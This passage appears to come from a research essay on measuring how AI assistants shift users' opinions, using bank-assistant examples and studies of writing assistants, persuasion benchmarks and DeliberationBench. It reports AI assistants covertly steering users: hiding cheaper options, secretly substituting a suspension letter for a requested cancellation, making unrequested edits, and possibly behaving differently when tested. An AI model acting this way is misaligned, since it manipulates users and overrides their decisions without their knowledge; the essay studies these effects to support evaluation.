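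Prediction errors partly cancel out over many users. GPT-4o's predictions were too low by 1.3 points on average, while Llama-3.1-70B's were too high by 2.8. This accuracy may be good enough to detect a large change after a software update, but a bias of this size could hide a small difference between two assistants or make one appear where none exists.

Even perfect predictions would leave two problems. Shen and colleagues gave the models each person's initial rating, which an ordinary log doesn't contain. The evaluator would also need a control group to tell how much of the predicted change the assistant caused.

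### Consent and privacy

To fill these gaps with real data, researchers have to record what people think about money, health or politics, and how firmly they believe it. In Shen and colleagues' study, participants consented to take part without knowing about the hidden incentives. An ethics board approved the deception, and the researchers told everyone at the end what the model had been trying to do. Participants could withdraw their data, and the consent form asked them not to type in names or passwords.

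A bank's customers have usually only accepted an app's terms, which is not the same as volunteering for a study of how easily they give way. Asking them properly for consent can bias the sample, since people who agree may be more trusting than those who refuse. If the bank randomly assigns versions of the AI system after people agree, the comparison between versions stays fair, but the result applies only to the kind of customer who consents. A test that withholds a sales pitch the bank already gives everyone is easier to justify than one that adds a pitch.

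The record of prior commitment needs particular care because it shows which customers are unsure of their plans and what payment would change their minds, which is information a salesperson would want. The outside researcher who keeps it from the assistant should also keep it from the bank's marketing department, and delete it when the study ends.

Privacy also makes results harder to check. De Freitas and colleagues published their data and code, but their ethics board did not allow them to share the conversations with Jessie, so other researchers can't reread the replies and decide who still wanted to leave. As a compromise, an outside auditor could read a sample of a deployed assistant's conversations on the company's own computers and take away only the counts.

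## When influence leaves no concession to count

To count a concession, an evaluator needs a user who holds a position, a record of that position from before the system had any effect, and a goal for the user to move towards. If any of these is missing, a system can influence people a great deal while the count stays low or at zero.

### Opinions that the system supplied

Nadia is 18 and has never thought about saving. She asks the assistant what people do with spare money, and it recommends the stock fund. By evening she is convinced that investing is sensible. The assistant may have supplied her entire opinion, but she made no concession because she had no position to give up, and any weight based on her prior commitment is zero.

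Writing assistants can have this effect because they suggest words before people have worked out what they think. In an early experiment, described in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society, a topic on which the researchers expected few entrenched views. About a third of participants wrote alone. The rest received suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

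In a survey afterwards, 35% of those who had written alone said social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those who had received favourable suggestions. Dahl's M was therefore 0.10. The critical suggestions moved opinion the other way by a similar amount. The suggestions affected people's posts from the first sentence, and the effect did not grow as people kept writing, so the researchers doubt that good arguments gradually won people over. They suggest that people without firm attitudes may infer their opinion from what they have just written.

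The researchers did not ask for opinions before the task, because answering might have committed people to a view. They asked at the end what participants had thought beforehand, but the suggestions had shifted these recollections too, by 14% of a standard deviation. An evaluator who relied on memory for the starting position would therefore record some people who had changed their minds as having always agreed.

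*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) extended this work in two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty, standardised testing and voting by felons (Science News, *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*). Attitudes again moved towards the assistant's side, and most participants noticed neither the bias nor its influence. Suggestions that appeared while people wrote had more effect than the same suggestions shown as static text. Warning people before or after the task did not help. Many people already have a view on the death penalty, so these results probably combine new opinions with changed ones.

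In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat (2026) offers an explanation based on interviews with 19 people and data from 1,291 writing sessions. Instead of thinking up ideas, writers read the AI's suggestions and decided whether to accept them. They still felt in full control because they could always edit the text.

An evaluator should suspect that users formed their first opinion during the conversation when many of them are unsure at the baseline, or answer differently on two baselines, and then agree with one another afterwards. The baseline should offer the answer "I have no view yet", since a forced choice would record Nadia as a weak supporter or a weak opponent. The evaluator should compare users who give that answer with their own control group and report their results separately, without a commitment weight. If 70 of 100 such customers buy the fund with the assistant and 30 of 100 buy it without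 the assistant, M is 0.40 even though nobody has conceded.

### Baselines shaped by earlier conversations

Earlier conversations may also have already changed a user's view. Suppose that before Amir first uses the assistant, he rates the fund at 20 out of 100, with a certainty of 80. He then talks with the assistant once a week. Each conversation raises his rating by 3 points, and his certainty falls by 5 points a week.

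| Session | Certainty before | Rating before | Rating after | Rise since that session's baseline | Rise since the first baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 20 | 23 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 | 60 | 32 | 35 | 3 | 15 |
| 10 | 35 | 47 | 50 | 3 | 30 |

The table gives Amir's true ratings, but each of his answers has a typical error of 5 points, so the difference between two answers has a typical error of about 7 points (5 × √2). Even if the assistant had no effect, a rise of 3 points or more would appear in about one session in three, so we can learn little about Amir from any single session. The 30-point rise since his first baseline is more than four times the 7-point error.

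Testing more people reduces the noise. With about 90 users in each group, the bank would have an 80% chance of detecting the 3-point effect if these errors were the only source of variation between people. But it would then report that a conversation moves people by 3 points, which sounds harmless, even though its regular users had moved by 30.

The fresh baselines also distort the weights. In an eleventh session, Amir goes from 50 to 53. By that session's baseline, he started undecided and conceded nothing, but by the first baseline he was a firm opponent who changed sides, and his concession would carry a high weight.

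The example assumes that none of the shift fades between sessions. If a tenth of the accumulated shift disappeared each week, Amir would reach about 40 after ten sessions instead of 50, and if half disappeared, he would reach only 26. In the policy experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, most of the AI's effect faded within months, but most regular users return to an assistant much sooner than that.

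*LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026) followed 770 Italian adults through four weekly conversations. Each participant discussed climate change, health misinformation or maths anxiety, keeping the same topic and model throughout. After every conversation, participants rated the strength of their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their view. Those who began highly convinced mostly stayed that way, while reports of changed opinions varied more.

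This is some evidence against steady accumulation like Amir's, but the design could have missed it. Participants gave their first rating after the first conversation, so the study didn't record any change during that conversation. It also had no group without AI to show how convictions would have changed on their own. Ratings typically moved by about 10 points from one session to the next. If all of that movement were noise, each answer would have a typical error of about 10 points, twice the figure in Amir's example.

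*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) held sessions at the start, after two weeks and after four weeks, and asked people to assess a news item before each conversation. An evaluator could combine the two designs by keeping the topic fixed and asking for a rating before and after every session.

Earlier conversations can also change how much people trust the assistant. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with a language model. In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, a model that had been right in all four earlier ones moved students' confidence towards its answer by 14 points more than a model that had been right in two. An evaluator who took a baseline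 only before the fifth conversation would attribute to the model's arguments an effect that came partly from the previous four conversations.

That carry-over depended on feedback. When nobody told participants the right answers, a model that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time and one that was always right 38% of the time. Reliance was high from the start and fell only when people saw evidence of mistakes. These experiments therefore provide little evidence that trust builds from one conversation to the next, although five short conversations are a limited test.

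A distinctive mistake can show that the assistant had already influenced users before the baseline was measured. Suppose the assistant has been telling customers that the fund returned 9% last year, when the true figure was 7%. If regular users answer 9% in the baseline questionnaire much more often than other customers do, the assistant has probably influenced them. People can carry an AI system's errors into work they do alone. In the third experiment of *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), a general warning made participants less likely to repeat the system's error once they worked without the system, although it did not stop them from following wrong suggestions beforehand. Warnings failed in the writing experiments, and the difference may be that this experiment used a classification task with right answers.

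The remedy is to record a baseline before the customer first uses the assistant and to keep it for every later comparison. One reading may not be enough. In an experiment reported in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged the emotions in sets of faces 150 times before they saw any AI judgements. Their first answers showed a small bias that disappeared in the later ones, so a baseline taken only from the first answers would not have reflected their settled judgement.

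The bank also needs a random group of new customers who go without the assistant for the whole period. If their average rating rises from 20 to 28 while that of regular users rises from 20 to 50, the assistant caused about 22 of the 30 points. Other systems may already have influenced the baseline, since a new customer may have asked a general chatbot about investing the week before. Lukes's concern about power that shapes what people want applies to this earlier influence, which the bank can't remove from the baseline using its records.

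### Missing options and hardened views

Joan has decided to invest £5,000 but not where. Another company sells a fund that charges a third of the bank's fee, but the assistant compares only the bank's own funds, and Joan picks one of them. The record contains no concession because she already planned to invest. Suppose 25 of 100 customers like her would have chosen the cheaper fund without the assistant, but only 5 do with it. By omitting that fund, the assistant has diverted a net 20 people from it. Bhat describes writers who judge the AI's ideas instead of producing their own, which suggests why users might not think of the missing option themselves.

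Reading the transcripts for false or pushy statements won't reveal the omission. Someone independent of the bank should list the reasonable options in advance and check which ones the assistant raises. The bank can also ask customers afterwards which alternatives they considered, and compare their answers with those of a control group. It can measure the effect on choices by randomly assigning some customers to a version that must mention the cheaper fund.

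A system can also influence users by keeping them from changing their minds. Imagine 100 customers who already own the fund when the market falls. Without the assistant, 30 would sell, but it reassures them and only 10 do. M is 0.20 for keeping the fund, yet none of these customers has conceded anything. Google DeepMind's measure of strengthened belief could detect some of this influence, but not in a customer whose belief was already at 100 and stayed there.

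In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 83 people discussed a topic with a chatbot that disagreed with them, agreed with them or gave both sides. Of those who talked to the opposing chatbot, 59% changed their opinion, compared with 33% for the reinforcing chatbot and 31% for the balanced one. The similar figures for the last two don't show that they were equally influential, because a participant who became much surer of the same opinion would not count as having changed it. With fewer than 30 people in each group, the study could also easily have missed a moderate difference.

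One simple check for hardening is to ask users how the conversation affected their view. *The As-If Machine* (2026), a study of AI-written scenarios about policy risks, has a separate code for answers saying that the task confirmed or strengthened a belief the person already held. The code doesn't apply if they describe the earlier belief as vague or uncertain. Asking users detects only the hardening they notice. A stricter test would show everyone a good opposing argument after the conversation and compare how much assistant users and a control group change their views.

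Sometimes AI hardens the opinions people express to others, while their own opinions may stay the same. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had 2,939 people write political paragraphs with and without AI. Another 11,091 people read the paragraphs without knowing which were which, and judged the writers to be more opinionated when AI had helped. The writers objected to many of the distortions but preferred the AI-assisted text even after learning about them. Surveying the writers' opinions before and after could miss this effect entirely. An evaluator should therefore save the unaided draft, as Saumure and Meyer did, and have readers rate both versions blind.

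### Goals that are unknown or vary between users

If a system pushes different users in different directions, the changes in their views can cancel out in the average. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. For half of the scenarios they then discussed, a chatbot tried to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5, and chose a direction at random for a rating of exactly 5. For the other half, a neutral chatbot talked about something unrelated to morality.

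| Scenarios | Before | After the conversation | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Neutral conversation | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |

With the two directions weighted equally, the average rating rose by only 0.43 points immediately after the conversation. If we instead score each change in the direction the chatbot was pushing, the average is 0.82 points. Recording the chatbot's goal for each user and topic, and scoring movement towards it, avoids this understatement. Participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the neutral one, so asking them which chatbot had tried to influence them would probably not have revealed the goal.

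The chatbot's rule also complicated the comparison because it pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme first answers tend to drift anyway. The control scenarios contained both high and low ratings, so drift in the two directions could cancel out. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out drift as the explanation. A clearer comparison would also apply the chatbot's rule to the control scenarios and score each rating change in the direction the chatbot would have pushed.

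If the evaluator doesn't know the goal, the system's instructions may help to find it. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) examined a tilt towards the pro-life side in contextual claims generated by Grok, xAI's model. The researchers removed its guidelines one at a time and compared the claims. One guideline increased the bias in claims on both sides of the debate, and the researchers detected no bias without it. Such a test can locate the source of a tilt but can't show that anyone intended it. Jakesch and colleagues note that a language model may be opinionated by accident. In that case, an evaluator can still calculate M for the direction of the tilt, without calling the users' movement a concession to a goal. A model may also behave differently when it detects a test, so the results may not show how it behaves with customers.

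If the evaluator can't establish a direction of influence, they can compare how far people's opinions move in either direction. Suppose customers' ratings of the fund change by an average of 12 points, up or down, after talking with the assistant, but by 4 points in the control group. The assistant has probably changed people's opinions, even if the average rating is the same in both groups. This comparison can't show whose interests the changes served.

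### Decisions handed to an assistant

An assistant that remembers its users may push them in the direction of their past statements. Yang tested six models in conversations about a senior employee whom an executive had removed. After ten rounds, the executive asked for a letter that contradicted the position taken so far. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote it in 4 of 45 runs, and GPT-5.5 wrote it in all 45. The five models tested without any history wrote every letter. Claude resisted bringing the employee back after a history that opposed his return, and resisted ruling it out after a history that favoured it. An evaluator who recorded a single outcome as Claude's goal would therefore have been wrong in some of the conversations.

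The models could alter the decision even when they supplied a letter. Of the 197 letters they supplied, 71 contained changes the executive had not requested, most often an apology or a softer tone.

Yang's experiment tested how such changes affect users' actions. Participants first used an assistant to write a letter supporting a start-up in which they had invested an imaginary $10,000. After another investor pulled out, they all chose to withdraw and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. When the assistant wrote one, 88.3% sent a letter that cancelled the investment, compared with 11.7% when it wrote a suspension letter instead without telling them. Participants who received the suspension letter rated the assistant's attempts to change their mind at 2.4 out of 7, about the same as those whose assistant had complied.

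At the end, 70.0% of those who received the substitute had changed their minds and wanted a suspension, but so had 43.3% of those whose assistant had complied. The substitution therefore accounts for about 27 points of the change in stated intention, compared with about 77 points of the fall in cancellation letters. The experiment shows how an assistant can override a user's decision, but not whether a longer relationship would make this easier, because everyone had the same scripted history with the assistant.

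People may also delegate more over time, which leaves fewer choices of their own to compare with the system's. In *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026), participants' odds of choosing a stronger form of delegation rose by about 22% with each successive task, but their trust showed no such trend. The researchers treat the result as exploratory because participants may have been getting tired or learning the task. Trust in a narrower sense does seem to matter, since *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) found that people who believed more strongly that the AI would be right were more likely to delegate decisions to it.

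When a user delegates a decision, the evaluator should save the user's instruction where the assistant can't edit it and compare it with what the assistant did. Before the assistant starts, users can also write down what they would choose in a random sample of tasks. If Helen tells the assistant to keep £10,000 in savings and it moves £2,000 into a fund, the bank's records will show the difference even if she never reads her statement.

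## When a concession does not show influence, or shows a legitimate one

A count of concessions can also be too high. An evaluator may record a concession when the assistant gave way more than the customer did, or when the customer agreed only to end the conversation. Even a concession that the assistant caused may be legitimate if the assistant gave the customer good reasons.

### When the system does most of the moving

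Suppose the assistant opens by recommending that Helen put all £10,000 in the fund, and by the end they both favour £1,000. If the evaluator compares only her final choice with the assistant's final recommendation, she appears to have followed its advice exactly. A record of both positions during the chat gives a different picture:

| Point in the chat | Helen's plan for the fund | Assistant's recommendation | Gap |
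|---|---|---|---|
| Start | £0 | £10,000 | £10,000 |
| After 4 messages | £0 | £6,000 | £6,000 |
| After 8 messages | £500 | £2,500 | £2,000 |
| After 12 messages | £1,000 | £1,000 | £0 |

The assistant closed £9,000 of the gap and Helen conceded the remaining £1,000. Her weight of advice is 0.1 if the evaluator uses the assistant's opening recommendation and 1.0 if they use its last one.

Language models often give way like this. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) recruited 266 Americans and assigned each person one of 50 controversial topics, such as whether high schools should require community service. Two of the three groups debated their topics for at least ten minutes with OpenAI's GPT-4o, which argued against the view each participant had just stated. One group used a standard chatbot, and the other used a personalised one that had been given each participant's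 background, general opinions and reasons. The control group read a fixed statement of the opposing case and could search the web.

Afterwards, Jiang and colleagues asked the participants for their opinion again and asked the model for its own opinion, given the conversation. They converted all the ratings to a 5-point scale and measured the size of each change, whatever its direction.

| | Fixed statement | Standard chatbot | Personalised chatbot |
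|---|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 83 | 84 | 82 |
| Average change in participants' ratings | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Average change in the model's ratings | None | 1.19 | 1.48 |
| Gap between them, before and after | – | 3.46 → 1.71 | 3.54 → 1.65 |

Participants who debated a chatbot changed their ratings only slightly more than those who read the statement, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model moved further, typically towards the middle of the scale rather than all the way to the participant's side. In 141 of the 166 debates, the two ended closer together. The model moved more in 90 of these (nearly two-thirds), the participant moved more in 43, and they moved equally in 8. A narrower gap therefore does not by itself show that the chatbot persuaded the participant.

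These figures have two weaknesses as a measure of concessions. The researchers ignored the direction of opinion change, so a participant who moved away from the chatbot's side added to the average as much as one who moved towards it. They also assigned the model its starting opinion, so some of its apparent movement may have come from dropping the role when they asked what it thought. Asking the model the same question after an unrelated chat would show how much.

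The researchers also had another model, GPT-4.1, compare each party's consecutive messages and label whether the later one agreed more with the claim, agreed less or showed no change. Changes became rarer as the debates went on, and they declined faster in people's messages than in the debating model's. Participants were therefore quite flexible early on, although most ended close to where they had started, and ratings from before and after the debate can't show that early flexibility.

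To build a record like Helen's, the evaluator can pause the chat every four messages and ask her privately how much she would now put in the fund. The evaluator asks the same question of a copy of the assistant that has the conversation so far, which keeps the answer out of the live chat. Because a model's answers vary, it is better to ask several copies and average the results. Someone should also read the assistant's messages, since what it argues to Helen may differ from what a copy reports. As with the baseline questions, a random half of customers should skip the pauses, so the evaluator can check whether answering affects the result.

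The wording of the question can also lead to a concession. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) reprints prompts that give language models the same opinion survey before and after a discussion. The second prompt includes the transcript and the model's earlier answers, and asks the model to "update" those answers based on the deliberation. This wording implies that a change is expected, so an evaluator would do better to repeat the original question unaltered.

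### Staged retreats

In Helen's chat, the assistant lowered its recommendation by £4,000 before she changed her position. It may have been accommodating her, or its concession may have persuaded her.

In 1975, Robert Cialdini and his colleagues showed that making a large request and then retreating to a smaller one can win a concession in return. They asked students at Arizona State University to take a group of young offenders on a two-hour trip to the zoo. Some of the students had first turned down a much larger request, to volunteer at a juvenile detention centre for two hours a week over two years. Half of these students agreed to the zoo trip, compared with about 17% of those who heard only the smaller request. The difference, about 0.33, is Dahl's M for the opening request.

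The researchers proposed that people who see the other side make a concession feel obliged to make one in return. Two further experiments supported this. The advantage disappeared when a different person made the second request, and when the second request was no smaller than the first. In *Do Social Psychology Findings Persist Over Time*, an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Oliver Genschow describes repeating the zoo experiment 45 years later with 410 people on a campus in Cologne. The results were almost the same.

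The technique's average effect across many experiments is modest. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, an older review that pooled the research, found a correlation of only 0.15 between the technique and compliance, even under the best conditions. The technique worked only when the smaller request followed quickly and the cause was socially helpful, so a bank might gain little from using it to sell a fund.

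If opening with an inflated request works for the bank, it can make the record of both positions misleading. Suppose the bank wanted only £2,000 from Helen, but its assistant asks for £10,000 and then lowers the request. When she puts in £2,000, the assistant seems to have given up four times as much as she did, although the bank got everything it wanted. This is another reason to take the goal from the system's instructions rather than from its opening request.

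If the instructions are unavailable, the evaluator can randomly assign customers to one of two versions of the assistant, one that asks for £10,000 first and one that asks for £2,000 from the start. If more customers invest £2,000 or more with the first version, the high opening request has an effect. The evaluator could then have a separate assistant make the smaller request, to help test whether a feeling of obligation causes that effect.

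A system can also stage a third party's change of mind. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow*, Sasaki and Inaba (2025) had GPT-4.1 try to persuade 480 people in Japan to eat more regular or more balanced meals. In three of the four groups, a second AI character called Yuu was also a target of the persuasion. Yuu began by raising doubts. It changed its mind in the third of five turns in two groups and never did in the other. One of the groups in which Yuu changed its mind had a friendly chat with it beforehand, as did the group in which it never did.

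Among people who had chatted with Yuu, attitudes changed by 0.63 points more on a 5-point scale when it came to agree than when it stayed doubtful. People with no companion changed by 0.36 points more than those whose companion stayed doubtful, so a companion that came to agree added only about 0.27 points compared with having none, and that difference could be due to chance. Without the friendly chat, a companion that came to agree produced no more attitude change than having no companion. The experiment is better evidence that a doubtful companion reduces attitude change than that a companion that comes to agree increases it.

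Participants' own acceptance rose sharply in the turn when Yuu agreed, but they gave those ratings afterwards, while rereading the transcript. They had also practised judging whether an AI character had accepted persuasion, which may have drawn their attention to Yuu's change of mind. The measure of attitude change also used different questions before and after. For example, participants first said how often they ate three meals a day, and later how often they would like to. Many people would like to eat better than they do, so part of the change would have appeared without any persuasion. Every group answered the same questions, so the comparisons between groups are still fair.

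If Helen's bank used a character like Yuu, M would correctly include its effect, but an evaluator might wrongly attribute the whole effect to the assistant's arguments. The record should therefore list every AI character in the conversation, along with its instructions.

### Agreement in words only

A retreat seems better at getting people to say yes than at getting them to act. University at Buffalo's *Famous 'Door-In-The-Face' Persuasion Strategy Results in Verbal, But Not Behavioral Compliance* (2012) describes a review of the technique's first 35 years, which found a significant effect on what people agreed to do but not on what they did. A later review, *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy*, found significant effects on both, with correlations of 0.14 for agreement and 0.08 for action. If the groups are the same size and half of all participants comply, these correlations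 correspond to 57% agreeing after a retreat against 43% without one, and 54% acting after a retreat against 46% without one.

People may also agree without conviction when nobody is using a persuasion technique on them. Helen might say the fund sounds good because she is polite, or because she is tired of the subject, as some of the consultants who questioned GPT-4 may have been. In a study, she might say it to give the researchers the result they seem to want.

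Several measures can help separate these cases from a changed mind. In this invented example, all the customers opposed the fund at the start, and the control group chatted about the app's features.

| What the evaluator counts | With the assistant | Control group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the bank, by name, that the fund is better | 40% | 12% | 28 points |
| Says so anonymously to an outside researcher | 28% | 10% | 18 points |
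| Says so anonymously the next day | 22% | 10% | 12 points |
| Buys the fund within a month | 9% | 3% | 6 points |

The bank randomly assigns people to answer by name or anonymously. The difference between the groups falls from 28 points to 18 when answers are anonymous, so roughly 10 points of the apparent effect came from people saying they agreed because the bank would know who they were.

The *delay* mainly helps identify concessions caused by fatigue. After a night's sleep, customers who gave in because they were tired can return to their original view. Some who were persuaded will also have had second thoughts, so the further fall of 6 points is an upper limit on the part due to fatigue, apart from chance variation. A delay of several months would be much harder to interpret, because real changes of mind fade too.

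Buying the fund costs more than giving an answer, but the 6 points don't show that everyone else was insincere, since some may need the cash. The bank can leave out most purchases made only to end an argument by letting customers cancel free of charge for two weeks and counting only the purchases they keep.

None of these measures fully removes the wish to please the researcher, since people can want to help even when they are anonymous. Researchers can check for this by telling a random half of each group that they expect the assistant to fail. If the assistant's effect is much smaller in that half, some participants in the other half probably conceded to please the researchers.

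### A false belief abandoned on good evidence

A caller says he is from the bank's fraud team and tells Leon to move his savings to a "safe account" at once. Leon is 95% sure the call is genuine. The bank's assistant, which has instructions to stop such transfers, shows him that the bank has no such account and never asks customers to move money this way. His estimate falls to 5%, and he leaves his savings where they are.

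This is a shift of 5.9 in log-odds, more than twice the largest shift among the customers judging the fund. Leon was also certain, and the matter was important to him, so an index weighted by prior commitment would give his concession one of the highest possible scores, even though the assistant helped him greatly. A fraudster's chatbot that moved him from 5% to 95% would have received the same score.

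A high score therefore can't be proof of wrongdoing, and the evaluator needs another standard for judging the change. In Leon's case, the standard can be the truth about the call. Questions such as how to reform taxes have no agreed answer, so an evaluator might instead ask whether people changed their minds as they would have after a fair discussion.

### DeliberationBench

*DeliberationBench*, the experiment in which people discussed policies with chatbots that had no side to promote, uses deliberative polls as this standard. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens state their views and receive balanced briefing materials. They discuss the issues in small groups, question experts who disagree with one another, and then state their views again. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method in the 1980s. In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner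 Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, who built the benchmark, argue that an AI system's influence should resemble that of a deliberative poll on the same topic.

The standard came from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. The polls had 2,460 participants in total and covered 65 proposals on subjects such as taxes, energy, voting and how chatbots should behave. In the new experiment, 4,088 Americans discussed one of 12 groups of proposals with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, or chatted about travel. For each proposal, the researchers compared the average change in support in the experiment with that in the original poll.

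Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the AI conversations. The association was statistically significant both for the questions about American policy (p = 0.02) and for those about AI (p = 0.01). It was absent among people who had chatted about travel, so simply using a chatbot doesn't explain it. The researchers found no reliable difference in how the six models affected people's views.

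On the questions about American policy, the polls had brought people's views closer together and narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10. After the AI conversations, that gap was practically unchanged (+0.03). Views were slightly more spread out than before, but the increase was not significantly larger than in the travel group. The researchers suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but did not test this.

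An association of this kind can also hide a bias. In the following invented example, the changes produced by both assistants correlate perfectly with those in the poll:

| Change in average support | Deliberative poll | Assistant X | Assistant Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal A | +0.8 | +0.4 | +1.3 |
| Proposal B | +0.2 | +0.1 | +0.7 |
| Proposal C | −0.4 | −0.2 | +0.1 |

Assistant X moves people in the same direction as the poll did on every proposal, but half as far. Assistant Y adds 0.5 points to the poll's change on every proposal, which turns the fall in support for proposal C into a rise. Adding the same amount to every value doesn't change a correlation, so the evaluator also has to compare the changes proposal by proposal. The researchers recommend investigating each large difference, with particular concern for those that benefit the company that made the model.

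#### Whether deliberation is a neutral standard

The main objection to the benchmark is that deliberation is not neutral either. Somebody has to choose what goes into the briefing materials, and the researchers accept that nobody can do this from a "view from nowhere". They also acknowledge that the ideal of deliberation comes from Western liberal democracy, and that people from other traditions may have different ideas of good influence. All of their data come from the United States. A different random sample of Americans might have changed their minds in other ways, and the polls go out of date as circumstances change, which is why the researchers left out immigration.

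They reply that people who disagree about taxes may still agree on a fair way to discuss them, so a process is easier to accept as a standard than a list of correct opinions. They also don't want developers to train models to match the polls, since an AI system might sometimes inform people better than a poll did. They treat a correlation near or below zero as a warning, but don't claim that a correlation of 1 would be ideal.

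This reply works better for a mismatch than for a match. If an assistant moves people in the opposite direction from a careful discussion, someone should find out why, even if the discussion was imperfect. A match could arise simply because the texts that the models learned from share the leanings of the experts who wrote the briefings. Kroner Dale and colleagues also point out that a model could move people in the "right" direction with faulty arguments or by presenting only one side.

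Helen's bank could run a small deliberative poll on savings accounts. Suppose that 15% of committed savers choose the fund after reading a balanced briefing and questioning independent advisers, compared with 40% after talking with the assistant. The extra 25 points wouldn't prove manipulation, but the bank would need to explain them. The comparison would be fairly demanding, because savers who spend a day with advisers learn much more than those who chat with an app for ten minutes.

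### Accuracy, disclosure and later endorsement

Since neither a concession nor a match with a poll shows that the influence was legitimate, the evaluator has to collect further evidence. Two assistants could have the same effect and still differ a great deal, as in this invented example:

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Dahl's M among committed savers | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Factual claims that were accurate | 98% | 81% |
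| Buyers who knew the fund's yearly fee | 90% | 35% |
| Buyers who knew that the bank wanted to sell the fund | 85% | 20% |
| Buyers who kept the fund after reading a full account | 88% | 52% |

*Accuracy* covers both what the assistant claimed and what customers believe afterwards. An independent expert can check the claims, but an assistant can mislead customers with true statements by leaving out the fee. A short factual quiz before and after the chat, also given to the control group, shows whether customers ended up better informed. Kroner Dale and colleagues similarly recommend using their benchmark alongside tests of whether a model increases belief in true information and represents different viewpoints fairly.

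*Disclosure* means that customers know what the assistant is trying to achieve and who profits. The bank can tell a random half of them this before the chat. If M falls sharply in that half, much of the assistant's influence depended on concealment. If M doesn't fall, the influence may still be unfair. In the bookshop experiment, labels and a warning barely reduced how often people chose sponsored books, although the model was still pushing those books as hard as it could.

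*Later endorsement* is whether customers stand by the change once they know how it came about. Some weeks after the chat, an outside researcher gives each buyer a full account of the bank's goal, the fees, any false claims and the alternatives the assistant left out. The buyer can then keep the fund or reverse the purchase at no cost. Buyers in the control group should get the same offer and the same facts about the fund, since some people always regret a purchase. If 90% of control buyers keep the fund, assistant A's 88% is unremarkable and assistant B's 52% is a bad sign.

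Asking people whether the chat changed their views does not show whether its influence was legitimate, because a person can notice a change without approving of how it happened. In *DeliberationBench*, about 44% of those who discussed a policy said the chat had changed their views.

Endorsement has its own weakness, because a customer whom the assistant has thoroughly persuaded may approve of the persuasion for that reason. Others may defend their purchase to avoid admitting a mistake, or because the fund has gone up. The full account should therefore include the best case for leaving the money in savings, and the researcher should compare answers from buyers whose funds rose with those from buyers whose funds fell.
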